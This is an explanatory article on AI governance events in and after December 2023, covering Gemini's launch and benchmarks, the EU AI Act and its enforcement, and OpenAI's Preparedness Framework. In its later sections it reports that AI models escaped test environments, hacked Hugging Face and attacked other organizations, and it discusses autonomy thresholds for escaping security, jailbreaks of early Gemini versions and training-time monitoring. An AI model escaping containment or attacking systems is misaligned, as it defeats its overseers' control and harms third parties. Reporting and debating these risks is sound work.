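# AI governance in December 2023: the EU AI Act deal, the New York Times lawsuit and three other events

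## AI at the start of December 2023 and the launch of Gemini

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and international agreements that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Five events shaped it in December 2023. Google launched its Gemini models on the 6th, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on the 8th, OpenAI published a draft safety framework on the 18th, a UN advisory body issued an interim report on the 21st, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on the 27th.

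All five events involved large language models, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. To make one, developers give a very large amount of text to a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and have it repeatedly predict the next piece of text. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on human ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and refuses some harmful ones.

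Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of text, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion pieces of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators like the figure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The AI Act would set a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

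Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Before a model is released, safety testers examine what harm it could do. They measure whether it gives useful help with, say, a cyberattack, and "red teams" try to get past its safeguards as an attacker would.

On 1 December 2023, the safety testing of AI models still depended mostly on companies' promises. In July, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, had made voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to allow outside testing before release. In September, the AI company Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for stricter safeguards as models became more capable. President Biden's executive order of 30 October, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.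 On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU issued a joint declaration on AI risk at the opening of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 17 November, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was reinstated and most of the directors were replaced.

### Three models, two of them available

Google had spent 2023 trying to catch up with OpenAI, whose GPT-4 had been the leading model since March. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) presented Google's response, a model in three sizes: Nano for phones, Pro for a wide range of everyday tasks, and Ultra, the largest, for the hardest tasks. Google trained all three on text, images, audio and video together from the start, whereas earlier systems had usually combined separately trained parts.

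Google added Gemini Pro to its chatbot, Bard, the same day, in English and in more than 170 countries and territories. It put Nano on one phone, the Pixel 8 Pro, to summarize recordings and suggest replies to messages. Developers got access to Pro a week later. Google did not release Ultra yet. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the company was still completing "extensive trust and safety checks", including red-teaming by outside parties, and refining the model with human feedback. Selected customers, developers and safety experts would try it first, before a wider release early in 2024.

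On launch day Google also published a technical report, *Gemini* (2023), by its Gemini Team. The team named the chips (Google's own, spread across several data centres for Ultra) and the broad kinds of training data, such as web documents, books and code. It gave parameter counts only for the two versions of Nano, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion. The main text gives no figure for training compute, a measure that lawmakers in Brussels were about to write into law.

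### How Ultra got 90%

Gemini Ultra's headline result was its score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. The Gemini Team reported 90.04% for Ultra and 87.29% for GPT-4. The benchmark's creators had estimated that human experts would score 89.8%, and Google said Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on the test.

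Both scores depend on a procedure that the team had devised and called uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. It works like this:

1. The tester has the model write out its reasoning and then answer, and repeats this 32 times for the same question. The answers can differ, because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. The tester counts the answers. If the most common one has a large enough share of the 32, it becomes the model's answer.
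3. If no answer reaches that share, the tester discards all 32 and takes the single answer the model rates most likely, with no written reasoning.

If the required share were 60%, at least 20 of the 32 answers would have to agree. If 25 answers were B, the tester would count B. If 12 were B, 11 were C and the rest were split among other options, the tester would use the direct answer instead. The team tuned the actual share separately for each model on a set of practice questions.

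The usual way to run MMLU is much simpler. The tester puts five worked examples in the prompt and takes one answer. On that method Ultra scored 83.7%, and GPT-4, by OpenAI's own published figure, 86.4%. The order reverses. An appendix to *Gemini* adds two more methods, and together the four look like this:

| Method | Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
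| Single most likely answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 reasoned answers, consensus only | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned answers, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads on three of the four. With written reasoning and a plain vote among 32 answers, it still beats Ultra by more than two points. Ultra takes the lead only when the fallback is added, which raises Ultra's score but not GPT-4's.

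Mixing a method that scores 85% with one that scores 84% can produce 90% because the two fail on different questions. Where Ultra's 32 answers agreed, using the vote instead of the direct answer added 6 points to the overall score (90 minus 84). Where they disagreed, using the direct answer instead of the vote added 5 (90 minus 85). So written reasoning helped Ultra a good deal on some questions and hurt it nearly as much on others, and the procedure separated the two groups well. Written reasoning apparently did little such damage to GPT-4's score.

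Both comparisons are accurate. Each gave the two models the same treatment, and the team printed both pairs of figures in the same table. But the five-example score is closer to what someone gets from asking once, while the 90% shows what Ultra can do when it generates 32 long answers to every question. The 90% is a reasonable measure of the model's upper limits, but it isn't what most people would understand by "outperforms human experts". On the usual five-example method, Ultra scored six points below the experts. Even its 90.04% beat them by only 0.24 points, which is about the standard error of such a score on a test of roughly 14,000 questions.

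The team also compared scores less carefully in its text than in its table. In the text, it compared Ultra's 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4%, which was GPT-4's score on the other method, so the gap grew from 2.75 points to 3.6. It also mixed methods on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. The team claimed a lead of more than five points by comparing a vote among 32 Ultra answers (62.4%) with a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4V (56.8%). When each model had one attempt, Ultra led by 2.6 points.

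Google claimed that Ultra set records on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Its lead over GPT-4 was small on some text benchmarks, such as 53.2% against 52.9% on competition mathematics problems, and larger on others, such as 74.4% against 67.0% on a standard coding test. Google's team acknowledged that benchmark questions or closely related text can leak into the training data, and it dropped one benchmark for this reason. On another, HellaSwag, it found that a hundred extra training steps on certain website extracts raised Ultra's score to 96.0%. The team chose to report a score of 87.8%, measured under a different test setting.

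Nobody outside Google could check Ultra's performance. Gizmodo's *Google Definitely Had Its 'Hands-On' That Gemini AI Demo* pointed out that Pro, the model people could use, trailed GPT-4 on MMLU by more than seven points. That comparison favored Google because it used Pro's score from eight reasoned answers per question (79.1%) and GPT-4's from one. When both models were given five worked examples, the gap was 14.6 points.

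### The duck video

Most people first saw Gemini in a video, "Hands-on with Gemini", which passed a million views in about a day. A person draws, gestures and holds up objects, and a voice comments as if it were watching. The voice describes a squiggle as it becomes a drawing of a duck, keeps track of a ball under three moving cups, and seems to invent a guessing game on the spot when given a world map.

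The Gemini video did not show a live conversation. Google confirmed to the BBC that it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text" (BBC, *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*). The company had published much of the method on launch day in a post for developers, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023). The post showed that for the cup trick, staff first explained a notation for the ball's position and gave the model two solved examples, and it still sometimes got the trick wrong. For the map game, staff typed in the rules and sample rounds, and the model supplied clues and judged the guesses from stills.

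Google told viewers of the video much less. A notice at the start read "Sequences shortened throughout" (Mon, 2024, *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*). Google added in the description, behind a "more" button, that it had cut the delays and shortened the outputs. Neither notice mentioned still images or typed prompts.

TechCrunch called the demonstration "pretty much faked", but Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of Bard, told a conference on 11 December that the video was "completely real", including the prompts and responses, and that Google had only shortened parts of it (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

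Hsiao's defence was that Gemini had produced the words, which few people doubted. Critics mostly objected to the inputs, and on that point the defence is weak. In the video the person asks for a game idea, but the typed prompt already contained the game. Recognizing a cup swap from labelled photographs is a real ability, and the BBC thought it impressive, but the video depicted Gemini following a moving ball by eye, which is a different ability.

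The matter ended when Google voluntarily unlisted the video after an inquiry by the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry. Unlisting a video removes it from search results without deleting it. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) announced this on 12 September 2024, nine months after the launch.

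### What Google disclosed about safety

Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Gemini had the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model so far, with new research on cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. According to the launch-day report, the developers ran their own tests during training. A separate group then ran other tests, using questions it kept from the developers. These included tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Outside experts looked for blind spots, and an internal council reviewed the project against Google's published principles.

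In the report, human raters preferred Pro's answers to those of Google's previous model on safety 68.5% of the time. Extra training cut the share of factually wrong answers on one test set from 7.9% to 3.4%. The report describes the process of testing for the dangerous capabilities that governments had just met at Bletchley to discuss, but it gives no findings. The team did not identify the outside testers. They promised more detail before Ultra's general release, but Pro was already in Bard.

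A later edition of *Gemini* filled much of the gap. Its summary of the tests is mostly reassuring:

- **Cyberattacks:** Ultra solved entry-level hacking exercises, and all the models struggled where an exercise needed longer planning.
- **Persuasion and deception:** the models deceived or influenced some human participants, with mixed results overall.
- **Acting on their own:** software agents running on Pro and Ultra were not close to succeeding at most tasks that involved acquiring resources or improving themselves.
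- **Weapons:** domain experts graded answers to 50 hostile questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the team judged the models unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

The team also admitted that simple tricks had made early versions comply with requests promoting violence and self-harm, and said it had used the finding to fix later versions. But the summary contains few numbers and does not specify what result would have stopped a release. OpenAI at least tried to specify this with a scale of risk levels in the draft framework it published twelve days after the Gemini launch.

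Google was late with documentation again in 2025. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March as an "experimental" version and published the model card, which summarizes a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. The documentation has since grown. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, October 2026) covers misuse risks one by one and has sections on independent external testing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 13 October 2026) sets out the company's approach to that model. Google's strongest model is now Gemini 4 Carbon, which was announced on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and became generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

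## The EU AI Act agreement of 8 December

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act late on Friday 8 December 2023, two days after Google launched Gemini. The law covers most commercial and public uses of artificial intelligence in the EU. They reached the deal in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (which represents national governments) and the European Commission (which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them). They spent most of the three-day final round debating whether developers of general-purpose models should have binding duties and when police may use facial recognition in public.

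### How ChatGPT upset the original plan

The Commission had proposed the law in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by the harm their use could do, and the final law kept the same four levels, which the European Commission's *AI Act* illustrates with examples:

- Unacceptable risk means a ban. Social scoring, in which people get worse treatment because of a rating of their behaviour, falls here.
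- High risk means that a system may go on sale only if it meets a set of requirements. Software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery is high-risk.
- Limited risk means a duty to inform. People who use a chatbot must know that they are talking to a machine.
- Minimal risk, as with a spam filter, brings no new duties.

Under the 2021 draft, a system's risk level depended on the purpose its maker intended. This works for an exam-marking program but not for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which will mark an exam, sort job applications or write a limerick depending on what the user types. OpenAI could have said it intended none of the risky uses. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model would then have had to vouch for the whole system, including training data it had never seen.

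The Council settled its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and left most of this problem for later. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, which gave it time to add duties for foundation models, the term most people then used for general-purpose AI models.

### The two disputes

Parliament wanted to impose basic duties on the developers of all foundation models. Supporters argued that some faults, such as skewed training data or responses that explain how to make a weapon, arise in the model itself, and only its developer can find and fix them. They didn't trust voluntary promises, which a company can drop when a competitor does.

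France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November 2023. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish information about their models and face no penalties at first. They argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology, and that the EU would be imposing untested rules on a field that was changing quickly. They also had companies to protect, as Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were among the few European developers of large models, and both lobbied against the duties.

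The governments were right that testing was immature. Google's launch-day report on Gemini described tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. But their plan didn't solve the problem of the small recruitment firm, which can't inspect or retrain a model it rents. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) describes the outcome as a compromise based on a Commission proposal, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the few that could pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm. The agreement also kept codes, but as a way for developers to meet binding duties.

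The negotiators settled the rules on models first and then got stuck on policing. In live facial recognition, cameras compare every passing face with a watchlist. Parliament had voted for a complete ban, on the grounds that it searches everybody, including people on their way to a protest, and sometimes picks out the wrong person. Even a system that wrongly flags one face in 10,000 would produce ten false alarms a day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers. National governments wanted police to be able to use live facial recognition in cases such as an abducted child or an expected terrorist attack, and they largely got their way. Parliament won several other bans that the Commission hadn't proposed.

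### The terms

The negotiators banned social scoring, manipulation that circumvents free will, and the exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty, according to eucrim's *AI Act*. They also banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or security cameras, and systems that sort people by traits such as religion or sexual orientation. CISAC's *Artificial intelligence act*, a reprint of the Council's press release of 9 December, also lists some kinds of predictive policing among the bans. Police may use live facial recognition only to look for victims of certain crimes, to prevent serious threats such as terrorist attacks, or to find people suspected of the most serious crimes.

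Makers of high-risk systems must check the quality of their data, document how the system works and arrange for human oversight, among other duties. Some organizations that use these systems must first assess the effect on people's rights. A late addition lets a maker decide that its product is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that files job applications by date could qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks the applicants could not. Gibson Dunn expected the exemption to cause legal uncertainty because companies would apply it to themselves.

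The Act sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must prepare technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, as Radel-Cormann (2024) reported in *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. The final law also requires a written copyright policy. EU law allows companies to mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, so the policy must cover how the developer finds and respects opt-outs. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test those models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

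The maximum fine for a banned use is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most other breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and the December deal set €7.5 million or 1.5% for supplying false information. In each case, the fixed sum and the percentage are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a banned use. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €35 million, over a third of its turnover, which is why the deal promised lower caps for small firms.

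The bans would apply six months after the law entered into force, the duties for general-purpose models after twelve months, and most other provisions after two years.

All this was a political agreement, and nobody had yet published a legal text. Officials and lawyers worked out the wording over the following weeks, and some of the details changed or became much more specific:

| Subject | Announced in December 2023 | Law of June 2024 |
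|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition of suspects | For "the most serious crimes" | For listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years; needs a national law and approval by a judge or independent authority |
| Emotion recognition at work and school | Banned | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Fine for false information | €7.5 million or 1.5% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Start of high-risk duties | After two years | After two years for uses such as hiring, three for AI in regulated products |

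### The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

The Council's press release described the models in the upper level only as "high impact". On 14 December, Gibson Dunn reported that the law would presume a model posed systemic risk if its developer had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it.

The 6 in the rule of thumb for training compute (6 × parameters × pieces of text) is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each piece of text. Predicting the next piece of text takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

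GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion pieces of text:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about thirty times below the threshold. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text would be well above it:

6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

In December 2023 the Commission expected the threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Gemini. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Gemini Ultra about 5 × 10²⁵, but neither OpenAI nor Google had published a figure. President Biden's executive order had set its main reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

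Compute is a practical test because it is easy to calculate in advance and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP also costs tens of millions of dollars, so universities and most start-ups will not cross the threshold by accident.

The main objection to the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less compute. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one piece of text. Only the parameters in use count in the formula, so training on 14.8 trillion pieces took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. The model still beat the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. Gemini Ultra, for instance, needed 32 answers to each question to score 90%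 on MMLU. A small model built for biology might also be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertising copy.

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is a poor measure of danger. It is more defensible as a way to decide which developers must run safety tests, which is roughly how the final law uses it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds or change the threshold. Even so, the threshold quickly became outdated, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it.

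### Reception

President Emmanuel Macron of France criticized the deal three days later in Toulouse, saying that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, while Britain, France's closest rival in AI, would have no such rules for foundation models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued in November that a model is like a programming language, and that governments ban malicious software, not the language it is written in. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model can write the malicious software itself. Mistral's models were then well below the threshold, and the final law exempted freely available models below it from most of the documentation duties. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, complained that firms would spend money on lawyers instead of engineers, and that the late addition of foundation models had undone the law's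 focus on uses of AI.

Rights groups were unhappy for the opposite reason. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, argued that the listed exceptions gave live facial recognition an EU-wide legal basis for the first time. Amnesty International had wanted a complete ban, and also objected that European companies could still export systems that were illegal in the EU. European Digital Rights' complaint is partly fair. The law forbids most live facial recognition, and no country may use the exceptions without passing its own law, but a government that wants such a law can now use the EU's exceptions as a template.

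Supporters of rules for the most capable models were more pleased. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had argued for years that without duties on the developers of these models, the burden would fall on smaller European companies that build on them. Creators' groups also welcomed the copyright rules. CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, applauded when the member states' ambassadors unanimously endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. France backed the text less than two months after Macron's speech.

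### The code and the delay

The EU published the law on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The first bans applied from February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission couldn't fine developers for breaching those duties until 2 August 2026.

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to meet those duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, developers decide in advance what level of risk they would accept in four areas (mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control) and report to the Commission on each model. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and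 Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the law. Signing is optional and doesn't fully protect a company. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that only formal technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models.

Standards were a bigger problem for high-risk systems. The law sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves Europe's standards bodies to work out what they mean for a product. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. National governments were late too. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement.

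The EU responded with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), records Parliament's vote on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June. The Parliament's timeline gives the adoption date as 29 May, apparently in error. The Omnibus became law on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. Those duties, for uses such as hiring and credit, now begin on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices are delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

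The official case for the delay is that without standards or working national authorities, compliance had become more burdensome than lawmakers expected. A company could have spent heavily on its own reading of "appropriate" accuracy, then found that the standard required something different. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that the EU has merely postponed them. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Rights groups object to the delay itself, because people whom software turns down for a job or a loan must wait longer for protection. The delay also gives companies more time to release products before the duties begin, and a rule mostly exempts systems already on the market by then, which strengthens the groups' case. The new dates may not hold either, since by October 2026 the standards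 bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

The amendment also tightened the law in places. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, including systems whose makers failed to take reasonable precautions. But it weakened one duty that was already in force. Since February 2025 companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they need only take measures to support this. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, is therefore not quite right that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

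### The first enforcement

The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Many had published only sketchy summaries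 of their training data, or no summary.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the harder cases. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the EU could even recall a model in extreme cases. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

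Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. No developer of a general-purpose model is known to have paid a fine under the Act.

A case against either company would depend on an exemption that dates from the December 2023 deal. The negotiators exempted systems used only for research, and the final text also excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that both incidents fall under this exemption because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The lawyers' reading follows the wording more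 closely, at least for an unreleased model. But it would mean that the AI Office can't act on a model's escape from a laboratory until the model is on the market, even if it has already broken into someone else's computers.

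## Two drafts for tracking AI risk: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the UN interim report

Two other documents published in December 2023 were not binding, unlike the AI Act, which was on its way to becoming law. On December 18, OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework, a detailed set of rules for testing its own models for catastrophic risks. On December 21, a UN advisory body published a draft report on how the whole world might govern AI, which contained hardly any rules.

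### How OpenAI's framework worked

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which followed the example of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, deals only with catastrophic risks, meaning severe harm to many people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. People had worried about such risks for years without measuring them much. "We really need to have science," OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

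OpenAI planned to track four categories of risk:

- **Cybersecurity:** the model helps people break into or disrupt computer systems.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats:** it helps people make such weapons.
- **Persuasion:** it changes what people believe or do.
- **Model autonomy:** it acts without supervision, for example by acquiring money and servers, copying itself or doing AI research.

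A model scores low, medium, high or critical in each category. In cybersecurity, a low-scoring model helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation. A medium-scoring model makes skilled attackers much faster, perhaps halving the time they spend on key tasks. A high-scoring model can attack well-defended systems by itself if someone supplies a detailed plan. A critical model can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". A model can also reach high or critical through its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

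Each model gets two scores per category. For the score before mitigation, testers use a version without safeguards and train it further for the misuse in question, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. For the score after mitigation, they repeat the tests with the safeguards in place. The rules use both scores:

1. OpenAI may release a model only if it scores medium or below in every category after mitigation.
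2. It may develop a model further only if it scores high or below in every category after mitigation. Work that makes the model safer may continue regardless.
3. If a model scores high or critical in any category before mitigation, OpenAI must tighten security so that nobody can steal it.

Suppose a new model can break into well-defended phones by itself. Before mitigation, it rates high in cybersecurity and low in the other three categories. OpenAI then trains it to refuse such requests and blocks suspicious accounts, so testers can get only medium-level help from it. OpenAI may now release the model and continue developing it. But it must still guard the model as a high-risk one, for instance by limiting access to its parameters to a short list of named staff, because a thief could train the refusals away. If the score had stayed at high despite the safeguards, OpenAI could have kept developing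 the model but not released it.

OpenAI promised to run the tests before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods. Going from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ takes about five doublings, so a developer would test about five times. Anthropic had committed to testing at every fourfold increase, which would mean two tests over the same range.

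The preparedness team runs the tests and writes a monthly report. A Safety Advisory Group, appointed by OpenAI's leadership from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and can do so without the group. The board receives the documents automatically and can reverse the decision.

### Praise, and doubts about the thresholds

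Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, welcomed the draft in *OpenAI preparedness framework*. He liked that OpenAI had publicly said in advance how security, release and further development would depend on test results. A company that waits for the results before deciding what counts as dangerous can always decide that its new model is fine. He hoped the finished version would have lower thresholds.

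Zvi Mowshowitz also found the draft better than he had expected in his long commentary, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He praised the frequent testing and the separate limits for release and further development, but he found many of the tests too vague to use. OpenAI's sample scorecard has "X%" in place of results and pass marks. The framework rates a model high in persuasion if it is as effective as "a country-wide change agent", and it isn't obvious how to test that. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to specify how many people a model must persuade, of what and under which conditions. OpenAI itself called its thresholds speculative.

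Mowshowitz also thought the critical thresholds were too high. A model can score critical on autonomy if it is able to escape OpenAI's current security. By the time a test reveals this ability, the model already exists and may already have used it, so he wanted OpenAI to stop whenever further training might plausibly produce such a model. The draft partly addresses this by requiring OpenAI to act on forecasts too. In one of its example scenarios, staff forecast a critical cybersecurity score six months ahead. But OpenAI could still train the model if it expected safeguards to bring the score down to high. The danger Mowshowitz had in mind would remain, because safeguards against misuse may not stop an escape.

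Mowshowitz also worried that the framework depends on good faith. A company can tune a model to pass particular tests without making it safer, and the engineers who find a problem cannot block a release. He compared this with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not stop. He wanted the preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto.

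The board's veto also looked weak after the directors failed to remove Sam Altman a month earlier. Mowshowitz was glad that the board now had a milder option than dismissing the chief executive, but he asked whether directors would feel able to use it. The veto itself added little, since they could presumably have overruled Altman before. The automatic reports were more useful. The old board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it, and the reports gave directors a better chance of knowing when to object. Objecting was still risky, because staff who had threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal could do the same over a cancelled product.

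### Version 2

The rules had little to do at first. When OpenAI published version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025, its tests had found that even its best models couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. It expected this to change soon, and it rewrote most of the scheme:

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
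|---|---|---|
| Categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
| Condition for release | Medium or below after mitigation | For High and Critical models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | High or below after mitigation | For Critical models, a halt until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |

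OpenAI moved several other dangers, including nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, to a list of subjects for research. It dropped persuasion from the framework. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would track only risks that met five criteria, one of which was that the harm must be immediate or impossible to undo. It would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

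Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the old critical level, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI's approach makes sense for present-day propaganda, which investigators can find by watching how people use a model, but much less sense for a model that would be dangerous to OpenAI's own staff before release.

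The most disputed addition concerns competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get help with an attack elsewhere, withholding it prevents little harm. But the clause makes OpenAI's standards depend partly on the least careful company in the field. If several companies had such a clause, each relaxation could justify the next, and the last condition would guarantee only that their safeguards stayed slightly better than the worst on the market.

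In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman thought version 2 was better than the beta but still inadequate. He credited OpenAI with explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and with covering the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes while staff use it internally. He objected that OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, which made the document a weak commitment. The beta was stricter on this point, at least on paper, because it required testers to attack the protected model and get no more than medium-level help. Version 2's phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves much more to the judgment of the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership.

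### The first Critical model

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. GPT-5.3-Codex became the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, an unreleased model.

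OpenAI was already dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face by some of its other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, stronger barriers between test environments and the internet, and constant monitoring of models during training. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

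On 1 September it confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web page. The model had also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient and released GPT-6 Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

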